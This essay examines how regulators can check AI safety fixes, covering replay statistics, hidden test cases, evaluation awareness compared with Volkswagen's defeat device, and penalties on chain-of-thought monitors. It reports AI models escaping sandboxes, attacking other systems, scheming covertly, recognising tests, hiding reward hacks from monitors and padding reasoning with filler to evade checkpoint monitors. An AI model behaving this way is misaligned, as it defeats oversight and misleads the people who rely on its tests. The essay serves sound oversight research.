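The severity ratings are also open to question. In one "low-severity" miss, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other OpenAI employees' machines without good reason. These actions did little harm, partly because they didn't work. A regulator would do better to rate an action by the harm it would have done if it had succeeded, and to have someone other than the developer assign the ratings.

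OpenAI notes in a footnote that a replay may not produce the same misaligned action every time, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. More runs can account for the randomness but not for a poor reconstruction. Only seeing the old version fail in the replay can show that the trigger is still there.

The replay tested monitoring, and the model still attempted misaligned actions for the monitor to catch, so OpenAI showed that it had suppressed the hazard better. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the company for pausing and publishing the details, but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to escape and get better at it. The token incident supports this objection, because the model responded to one control by finding a way past it.

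That incident also shows why a replay has to use a live agent. OpenAI later ran its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions, over recordings from the Hugging Face break-in and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But a recording can't show what an agent would have done after the monitor stopped it.

The monitor has also changed since the replay. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has kept adjusting it to interrupt users less often. The company says this has not weakened the safeguards, which may be true, but the published result was measured with the earlier settings. A regulator could ask for the same replay after each substantial adjustment.

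OpenAI has not said in any of its accounts that the model in the July 20 post was also responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, though readers could easily assume so because it announced its role in the break-in the next day. The July 21 announcement refers to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable internal model. The August account traces the main model to training runs that began in May and June, without mentioning the speedrun or the earlier pause. OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards described in the July 20 post off during the evaluation that led to the break-in, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack, so the replay results did not apply to that evaluation.

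### How many clean runs are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of no failures in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs and the developer changes nothing, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 replays is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A developer could therefore report 50 clean replays in good faith without having fixed the failure.

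The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good once *n* is more than a few dozen.

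| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an unchanged system with a 2% failure rate would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 36% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Practically zero |

So fifty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate three times the original. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean runs. Even a rate of 0.2% may be too high for a widely used product, because it would produce 2,000 failures in a million sessions.

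These figures also give the likelihood ratio for a replay. If a fixed system never fails, it is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.7, times as likely to produce 50 clean runs as a system that still fails in 2% of runs. Starting from even odds, 50 clean runs raise the probability of a fix to about 73%. But a mitigation often makes a failure rarer without eliminating it. If a suppressed system now fails in only 0.2% of runs, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and 50 clean runs give almost no evidence of a fix.

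One failure in 1,500 runs raises the upper bound from 0.2% to about 0.3%, and the tester would need roughly 2,400 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 0.2%. This gives a developer a reason to explain the failure away or start again. A system that really fails 0.2% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 1,500 runs without a failure, so a developer that ran 14 such batches would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one clean batch to show the regulator.

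The regulator should therefore agree on the number of runs and the definition of a failure before testing starts, and receive every result. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that likewise starts by defining the event, before estimating how often it happens. In OpenAI's replay, for example, a command that timed out could count as a failure or not, depending on the agreed definition.

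### Why related prompts count for less

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. A tester can meet this assumption for one fixed prompt by restoring the environment and using fresh randomness each time, but the result then applies only to that prompt. Regulators usually want to know how often the system fails across the situations in which people will use it, and a thousand runs of one prompt cover only one situation. The models trained on poisoned fish recipes would have passed any number of tests that asked about a road trip and still misbehaved when asked about a fishing trip.

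Most replay tests fall somewhere in between, with several runs of each of several related prompts. Statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula for clustered samples:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ (rho) measures how closely runs of the same prompt resemble one another. It is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result.

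Suppose a test runs 50 prompts 30 times each, and all 1,500 runs are clean. With ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the test is equivalent to about 97 independent runs and the upper bound rises from 0.2% to about 3%. With ρ at 1, the test is equivalent to only 50 independent runs and the bound is 6%. Running 1,500 different prompts once each would be much better, provided they differ in more than wording. If another model writes them by paraphrasing each of the 50 prompts 30 times, they may behave much like the original 50.

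ρ can't be estimated from runs that all pass, because they look the same whether or not the prompts matter. It can be roughly judged from the old version's results. If the failures are spread evenly over the prompts, ρ is probably low, and if three prompts produce nearly all of them, it is high. The mitigation could change the pattern, so this is only a rough guide, but it is better than assuming independence.

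Agents can also affect one another's runs directly, as the ExploitGym agents did through their message board. Hundreds of runs on a shared server might be clean only because no agent had yet left the first note. If runs share a server or any other place where agents can leave messages, testers should count the whole batch as one trial until they have ruled out communication.

### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

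Some failures are serious enough that a regulator would want a bound far below 0.2%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, plain sampling would need 300,000 clean runs at the upper end of that range and three billion at the lower end.

One alternative is to divide the path to a failure into stages. Suppose one run in ten reaches an early warning level, one in ten of those reaches a higher level, and so on through five stages, the last of which is the failure. Multiplying the five probabilities gives one in 100,000, even though no single stage is rarer than one in ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses a method of this kind, setting the levels based on the scores that the samples reach.

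*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation at intervals and shifts sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activity. In weighted sampling of this type, copies of a promising partial answer share its original weight, so copying it doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate. The method needs no extra training, and Liu and colleagues found it more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

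*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead retrains the model's weights to help find the rare event, without needing examples of the failure to start from. This is useful after a repair, when there may be no failures left to learn from. The paper also distinguishes this work from *red teaming*, in which testers search for inputs that make a system fail. Finding such an input can disprove a claim that the system will never do something, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs, which has to be estimated.

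A regulator could use these methods to direct a replay, but the methods are probably not ready to close a finding by themselves. Part of the evidence in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* concerns the chance that a one-layer model will produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word), a much simpler event than an agent leaving its sandbox after an hour. Staged methods also depend on a signal that a run is heading towards failure, and if the model can fail by a route the signal misses, the estimate may be far too low. Methods that read a model's internal activity or retrain it need more than chat access, so the developer would have to run them or give the regulator access to the weights.

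### Cases the developer has not seen

Developers have good reason to train on past failures. OpenAI says that better results on evaluations it built from incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. But once a developer has trained a system on a case, passing that case mainly shows that the training worked on it. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the environments it replayed out of training.

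A regulator can check whether a repair was fitted to known examples by holding some cases back. It might construct 100 variants of a reported incident, give the developer 50 to help with the repair and keep the other 50 secret. If the repaired system fails in 0.1% of runs on the shared cases and 3% on the held-out ones, the developer has probably fitted the repair to the shared cases. Similarly low rates on both sets would suggest that the repair works at least for the kinds of variants the regulator constructed. The regulator should split the cases randomly, because otherwise the held-out ones may be harder.

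Publishing a case can spoil it even if no developer trains on it, because a model with internet access can look it up during the test. ExploitGym's code was public on GitHub, and OpenAI found that agents could easily use it to work out how to produce the expected answers. Published material is also hard to withdraw. In the speedrun, OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used its method. They included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the contest. Opus 4.7 credited the source in its entry, but a model that had absorbed a published safety test during training would not give such a credit.

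Held-out cases also become less useful once the developer has seen them. If the regulator runs them on the developer's servers, the prompts may stay in the developer's logs, so the regulator needs either a separate copy of the system or an enforceable rule against keeping and using the records. Reporting a failure in enough detail for the developer to repair it also reveals the case. The regulator can then move that case to the shared set and write a replacement. It could first report only the number and general type of failures, which would keep each case usable for longer but slow the repair.

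A developer could fairly object that it can't contest a test it can't see. Test cases are often faulty, and secret ones get less scrutiny. For example, some of the ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved may have no known solution. Before relying on a held-out case, the regulator should confirm that the old version fails it and that an acceptable response is possible. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could check both and examine any case the developer disputes.

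## Testing a system that may recognise the test

Keeping test cases secret stops a developer from training on them, but a system that can tell tests from ordinary use may still pass every one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests this way for years. When the company offered a repair, California officials changed the test and found that the repair did little. Some AI models now also detect that they may be under test, although nobody designed them to, which makes California's method harder to apply.

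### How Volkswagen's cars passed

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. To measure the exhaust, a technician runs the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The technician follows a published pattern of speeds, called a drive cycle. Using the same pattern every time makes results comparable between cars, but it could also let a car's software recognise the test.

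In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which settled the criminal case in 2017, Volkswagen admitted to writing software to cheat US emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the new US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and still attract enough buyers. They programmed the cars to recognise the official test cycles and switch to a "dyno mode" that met the limit. On the road the cars weakened their emission controls, and NOx sometimes reached 35 times the standard.

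The first public evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. In 2014 they reported on three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two were Volkswagens, and their NOx emissions reached about 40 times the limit for laboratory tests.

This didn't prove that the cars were cheating. Some difference was expected, because roads have hills and traffic that a laboratory cycle leaves out. In October 2014, Volkswagen staff similarly told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. Road driving alone was a poor explanation, because the third car in the study, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit, but the study could not identify the actual cause.

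### The recall that did little

In December 2014 Volkswagen offered to remedy the problem by recalling cars to update their engine software. The Maryland Attorney General, who sued the company in 2016, quotes submissions to the regulators in which Volkswagen called the update "pro-active" and an "upgrade". Volkswagen promised a more accurate model of the soot filter and a fuller supply of ammonia in the catalyst, but didn't explain why the cars needed either. The claim was close to useless as evidence of a remedy because it contained no figure that a test could contradict. The lawsuit alleges that Volkswagen's engineers expected NOx to remain at ten times the limit in cars with the first-generation engine and five times the limit in cars with the second.

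CARB began its own tests of the remedy in May 2015. According to its September 18 letter to Volkswagen, it first ran an updated car from model year 2012 through the official cycles, and the car exceeded the NOx limit on some of them. It then drove the car on the road with portable equipment and found that emissions had fallen somewhat but were still much too high. A road test can't easily show why, because speed, load and temperature all change at once. CARB therefore put the car back on the rollers and ran one section of the official cycle repeatedly.

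This worked because of how the car cleaned its exhaust. It injected a urea solution that released ammonia into a catalyst, where the ammonia turned NOx into harmless nitrogen and water. After the update, the car injected more urea when it started. But according to the Maryland lawsuit, CARB found that the software filled the catalyst only once per drive, so NOx kept rising on any cycle longer than 1,400 seconds. On some cycles, the software might never start filling the catalyst.

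The first continuous drive in the official test lasts about 1,370 seconds, or 23 minutes. A car that filled its catalyst once, at the start, could therefore look clean for almost exactly that long, but many ordinary journeys take longer.

CARB's repeated cycle was an *off-cycle test*, which uses normal conditions but departs from the official procedure that the system could recognise. The road tests had already shown that something was wrong. CARB kept the rollers and the speed pattern and changed little except the length, so it could trace the extra NOx to the way the car dosed its urea. The lawsuit alleges that when Volkswagen learned of CARB's plans for special cycles, one of its engineers wrote to colleagues, "Come up with the story please!"

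CARB was less careful with Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-litre engines. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that had developed the engine, confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi staff falsely assured CARB of this in a presentation on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

Volkswagen had also used an update to make the cheating work better. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that each car started in road mode, and they added a steering wheel check to detect dynamometer tests, in which nobody turns the wheel. Volkswagen installed this in existing cars during maintenance. It told regulators that an update in or around 2014 was an improvement, which was partly true,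 since the change was meant to protect the parts. A regulator that looked only at hardware failures might have counted it as a successful fix.

### How the admission came about

CARB and the EPA did not find the software by testing. They ruled out Volkswagen's other explanations for the results one by one, according to the EPA's notice of violation. They also refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and cars began to pile up in the ports.

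At a meeting on August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3. On September 18, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

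Volkswagen then had 45 business days to propose a recall. CARB rejected the proposal in January 2016 and did not need to test any cars to do so. According to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, the plan had gaps, described the repairs too vaguely for a technical evaluation, and did not adequately address their effects on performance, emissions and safety. Those effects mattered to owners because a repair that cleans the exhaust can also make a car use more fuel or urea.

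Repairs that the agencies could accept took much longer and differed between engines. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists the first approval in January 2017, for model year 2015 cars only. In May 2017 the agencies approved a modification for 2012 to 2014 Passats with automatic gearboxes, but in September they refused the one for the manual version. Approvals for some of the larger cars continued until July 2018. A regulator that had tested one repaired car and closed the whole case would have been wrong about some of the others.

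### What makes software a defeat device

Carmakers may legally let a car adjust its emission controls. US rules call any part of the design that does this in response to temperature, speed, gear or a similar measurement an *auxiliary emission control device*, and the maker must disclose and justify each one. Such a device becomes a *defeat device* if it makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet. The rules make exceptions where:

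- the official test already substantially includes those conditions;
- the car needs the device to prevent damage or an accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires.

Emergency vehicles also have an allowance. The first exception makes sense because a loss of emission control during the test shows up in the result, so the device hides nothing. The second exception has to be narrow because almost any engine would last longer with its emission controls turned down.

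Under this definition, a regulator has to show what the device does, in which conditions, and that no exception applies. It does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, because the definition doesn't mention intent.

The EPA also had the power to run off-cycle tests long before 2015. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) allowed it to test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. The agency had rarely made much use of that power, and Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that routine checks on cars already in use had shown no problem.

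A week after the notice of violation, the EPA changed its practice. It wrote to all manufacturers warning them to expect additional tests, which it did not describe, beyond the standard cycles (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Chris Grundler, an EPA official, told reporters that carmakers would not learn what the tests were (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). The carmakers still knew the NOx limit and that the test conditions had to resemble normal driving, so they could not fairly complain of a secret standard.

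The new approach produced results within six weeks. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), a letter dated November 2, reports that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with the 3.0-litre engine behaved on the new cycles like the cars on which Volkswagen had already admitted cheating. The EPA and Environment Canada tested two similar cars and found the same. On the day of the letter, Volkswagen denied installing forbidden software in these engines, but Audi admitted to the EPA on November 19 that they had it.

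### A fall in misbehaviour that awareness might explain

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model can develop it without being programmed to, because its training text includes descriptions of AI safety tests and its later training uses artificial tasks. The model can notice clues such as a company with an implausible name, a password left in an obvious place, or a story in which every detail leads to one temptation. Evaluation awareness matters to a regulator if it changes how the model behaves.

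OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, ran into this problem while checking a mitigation. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, as a stand-in for *scheming*, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals of its own. The researchers gave OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini written principles against acting covertly, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

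The team then tested the models on 26 kinds of evaluation, with more than 180 environments, that differed considerably from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. General training to make models more capable also increased such remarks, so the anti-scheming training was not the only cause.

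To find out whether this awareness affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited their written reasoning. They deleted or replaced passages about being tested, then let the model continue from there. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The researchers concluded that awareness might account for some of the improvement, but did not estimate how much.

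If the training had changed only how often o3 suspected a test, and o3 always behaved when it did, suspicion would have had to stop about 97% of covert actions to cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. That seems a lot for awareness alone, so the training probably did some real good. But nobody can rule out that awareness explains the whole drop, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

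Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package during one of Anthropic's tests. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

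The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

### Why the same figures fit a fix and a suppression

If Anthropic has removed whatever made Mythos 5 reach outside its sandbox, the new model would do so in about 3.1% of comparable situations, whether it suspects a test or not. If the tendency remains and suspicion blocks it, the rate would be much higher whenever the model takes a situation for real. In the extreme case, where suspicion always prevents the behaviour,

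measured rate = share of runs without suspicion × rate in those runs

With a measured rate of 3.1%, the rate in unsuspecting runs depends entirely on how many such runs there were.

| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Implied rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

At 92%, the new model would be no better than Mythos 5 whenever it believed that a situation was real. The institute's figure is higher still, but it isn't a reason to think that the true rate is 78%, because the institute tested an earlier version in different scenarios, and a model that considers a possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. The calculation only shows that when suspicion is so common, a low measured rate is weak evidence about the model's behaviour in real use.

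Another of Anthropic's results suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. Claude Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5.5 is among the recent models that voiced less suspicion, a model can score about 3% without being as wary as Mythos 5.2. The two models differ in other ways, though, and unvoiced suspicion could affect both.

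Sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test would not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour either. Scenarios that look artificial may also be less tempting or easier to refuse, so the runs without suspicion could have a higher failure rate even if suspicion had no effect. A tester has to vary the model's suspicion while holding the scenario constant, as CARB did with the length of its drive cycle.

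Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models attacked real companies after reasoning that the targets belonged to an exercise. Volkswagen's engineers suspected a similar confusion in 2012, when cars seemed to remain in dyno mode on the road. A model that expects tests everywhere may be careful when it thinks someone is grading its honesty and reckless when it thinks the systems in front of it are fake. Regulators therefore need to find out whether this belief makes behaviour better or worse for each hazard.

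### Making the test harder to recognise

The most obvious response is to make tests more realistic, and a tester can measure how well this works. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people were better at telling tests from real use in transcripts of agents' work than in chats.

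A regulator could use the same measure on its own tests. If a capable model can't distinguish the tests from real transcripts, a pass is stronger evidence. If it can, the testers can ask it which details revealed the test and remove them. This takes few resources and needs no access to the weights.

Making a test realistic won't work for every hazard. Real users seldom leave an agent alone with an unguarded password and a reason to steal it, so the opportunity itself is a clue that the scenario is a test, however realistic the other details are. Removing the opportunity would make the scenario realistic, but it would no longer test for the hazard. Models are also likely to get better at spotting tests, so a realism score from one model may not hold for the next. The model under test may not answer honestly when asked how realistic a scenario is, so testers should also ask other models.

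### Building tests from real use

A tester can instead start from real interactions. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one way to do this. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the model's last answer, and has a new model write its own. Because a real person wrote the user's messages, the conversation contains few signs of being a test. OpenAI found that its models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in actual use.

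The method can also expose failures that nobody had thought to test for. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A regulator checking a repair could run a replay test in a real setting instead of a reconstructed one, by taking conversations in which the old model failed and seeing whether the new model fails too.

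The method is much harder to apply to agents. A conversation needs only text, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs, so the tester has to simulate whatever has changed since the original session. The simulation may bring back the clues the method was supposed to avoid. The earlier messages also come from an exchange with a different model, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new one.

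Rare hazards are a further problem because, by the 3/n rule, a regulator can need millions of clean samples. The sample also comes from the developer's own records, so the regulator should choose it at random, or at least set the rule for choosing it. In either case, the developer has to protect users' privacy. Even so, for common failures in chat, this is probably the closest equivalent to putting measuring equipment in a car and driving it on the road.

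### Lowering the model's awareness

A tester with access to the weights can leave the scenario as it is and change the model's belief about it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that this can work. They first created something close to a harmless defeat device by training a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in computer code, when it thought it was under evaluation, and to leave them out in ordinary use.

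Next, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test with its activity on prompts that suggested real use. They used the difference to steer the model's activity away from "test" as it wrote. The model then wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of an evaluation. The researchers had calculated the difference using a copy of the model made before the special training, which is encouraging for regulators, who would not know in advance how a model had learned to behave differently during tests.

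In 2025, Anthropic used a similar technique to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The model may have stopped holding back, or the disturbance may have damaged its judgement in general. To tell which, a tester can apply equally strong disturbances in random directions and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

If the hazardous behaviour does not increase, the result is also ambiguous, because the intervention may have failed to lower the model's awareness of the test. The tester should first try the procedure on a model like the one Hua and colleagues built, where the right answer is known. Editing the model's written reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo did, lets anyone read the change. This works less well if the model has learned to leave out mentions of being tested, for instance because its developer penalised them.

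The most useful evidence would come from testing at several levels of suspicion. Suppose a tester runs the same scenarios with the model suspecting a test in 90% of runs, then 50%, then 10%. If the developer has removed the cause, misbehaviour should stay at about 3% throughout. If the model still misbehaves in 30% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does, the rate would climb from 3% to 15% and then to 27%. This is the closest equivalent to CARB's longer drive cycle, which exposed the car through its rising NOx emissions. Most real results will probably fall between these two patterns, and the slope would show roughly how much of the improvement depends on the model's suspicion.

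### Checking the service unannounced

A regulator can also open an ordinary account and use the product as a customer would, much as investigators pose as users to test online platforms. This tests the whole service, including its filters and standing instructions, without needing the developer's cooperation. It can also reveal whether the developer gave the regulator a different version from the one it sells. If the same 2,000 prompts produce four failures in the copy supplied for testing and 60 in the public service, the tested copy does not represent the product.

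An unannounced check from a private account hides the regulator from the company, but the model may still recognise the test if the prompts look artificial, just as it might in a laboratory. The company may also eventually identify the regulator from its payment details or an unusual run of similar questions, so the regulator has to vary both.

Serious hazards are difficult to test with unannounced checks. To see whether an agent would break into another company's systems, an inspector would have to give it a real opportunity to do so, and could then be responsible for the damage. Unannounced checks work best for failures that are visible in the agent's answers, such as dangerous instructions or false claims about completed work.

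### Where the Volkswagen comparison breaks down

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, and their supervisors knew its purpose. Some employees objected, managers overruled them, and staff later destroyed documents. All this made the scheme criminal, but also possible to uncover, because the rule for switching modes was in the software and people could explain it, as one of them eventually did.

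Perhaps nobody knows whether an AI model is recognising its tests. The developer didn't write a rule for recognising them, can't look one up in the weights, and may be as unsure as the regulator whether an improvement will last outside the laboratory. When CARB withheld its approval in 2015, it put pressure on people who knew the answer. An AI developer under the same pressure could truthfully say it didn't know, so a regulator would have to base approval on experiments rather than on an explanation.

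The measurements are also less clear-cut. CARB could compare grams of NOx with a legal limit, and the cars had two distinct modes. A model's suspicion comes in degrees and may change from one sentence to the next, and people can disagree about whether a given action counts as misbehaviour. There is also no agreed list of normal conditions for a system used for everything from homework to running servers. However, many models still write in their reasoning that they have detected a test, an indication that regulators did not get from Volkswagen's cars.

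The legal definition of a defeat device applies to AI better than the story of the emissions fraud does, because the definition depends on effects rather than motives. A regulator could check whether a model's safe behaviour weakens under normal conditions that the official tests leave out. If it does, the finding should stay open whatever the developer knew, though intent would still matter for the penalty.

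A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best test scores may unintentionally choose the one that is best at recognising tests. A regulator should therefore ask which tests the developer used to choose between versions, and base its own decision on different tests.

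## When training removes the warning sign and leaves the behaviour

Developers often find failures through a *warning sign*, such as a model writing in its reasoning that it is about to cheat. If training penalises the sign, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. The developer then counts fewer incidents and may report in good faith that the problem has shrunk.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, producing a text called a *chain of thought* (CoT). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text for warning signs can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. This makes it tempting to use the same monitor in training and subtract points whenever it detects a plan to cheat.

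A small example shows how this can backfire. Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of a set of coding tasks, and can pass the tests on all of them by cheating. It earns 1 point for passing and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. Honest work then earns 0.4 points per task on average, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 1. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so it favours silent cheating. What the developer counts is

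detected cases = actual cases × share of cases that show the sign

and a penalty on the sign can reduce the second factor without touching the first.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, with a penalty in the reward based on a monitor of its written reasoning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. OpenAI has since had a policy against grading the written reasoning of its reasoning models during training.

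### What Google's percentages measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts figures on the effect. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes three results, and each measures something different:

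- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
- Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common.

The 61% fall is in wording, not in the number of hacks or the number the model admitted to. The 11.2% and 36.4% are the shares of hacks that the model did not mention, not shares of all its answers. The share it did mention therefore fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a much smaller drop than 61%.

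The table below starts from 1,000 hacks and assumes that hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Hacks it did not mention | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

A developer that counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement, while the actual number of hacks rose by about 26%. The 26% is only a rough estimate, because an honest solution can share some features with a dishonest one. But even if the total had stayed at 1,000, the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen by 28%, to 636, with no change in behaviour.

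In a similar run used for comparison, hack-related wording stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made such wording disappear in the other run. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, which may have grown because it earned rewards.

The effect may be stronger in some models than in others, because a model with more control over what appears in its reasoning can presumably drop a penalised phrase sooner. Cheng observes that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had at release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

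### The same score in good runs and bad ones

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low monitor score can at least distinguish a successful mitigation from a failed one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on short programming problems. Each problem had one test the model could see and two it could not. The reward depended on the visible test, so the model could earn it by writing a program that returned that test's expected answer.

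Their monitor interrupted the model's reasoning partway through, made the model answer at once, and checked whether this answer matched its final one, rather than searching the reasoning for incriminating words. A model that copies the answer from the visible test has it from the start, whereas a model that is working the problem out usually doesn't. One version checked at five points and another only at the one-quarter point. The model received a lower reward if it committed to its answer early.

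Zhou and Tao ran each version three times, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 answers from each finished model. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

| Training run | Median monitor score | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98.4% |
| Five checkpoints, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Five checkpoints, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% |
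| Five checkpoints, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% |
| One checkpoint, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% |
| One checkpoint, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% |
| One checkpoint, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% |

All six monitored models had a perfect median score, although half of them hacked almost every problem. The averages were no more helpful, since among the three models with one checkpoint, the one that hacked 93% of the time had a lower average score than the other two.

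The reasoning text suggests that the models avoided detection by writing filler until after the monitor had looked, then copying the expected result. In the second run with five checkpoints, all 128 answers opened with a promise to read the test cases carefully.

A different monitor failed because the training software read the model's internal activity at the wrong point. The monitor had passed a trial on stored examples, where it read the activity at the end of the program and ranked a hack above an honest answer about 78% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In training, the software added a question about whether the model had been truthful and the answer "Yes", then read the activity after that text. The score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, and all three models trained with the monitor hacked at least 95% of the time. A regulator can easily catch this error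 by asking the developer to run the installed monitor on known failures and show that the score rises.

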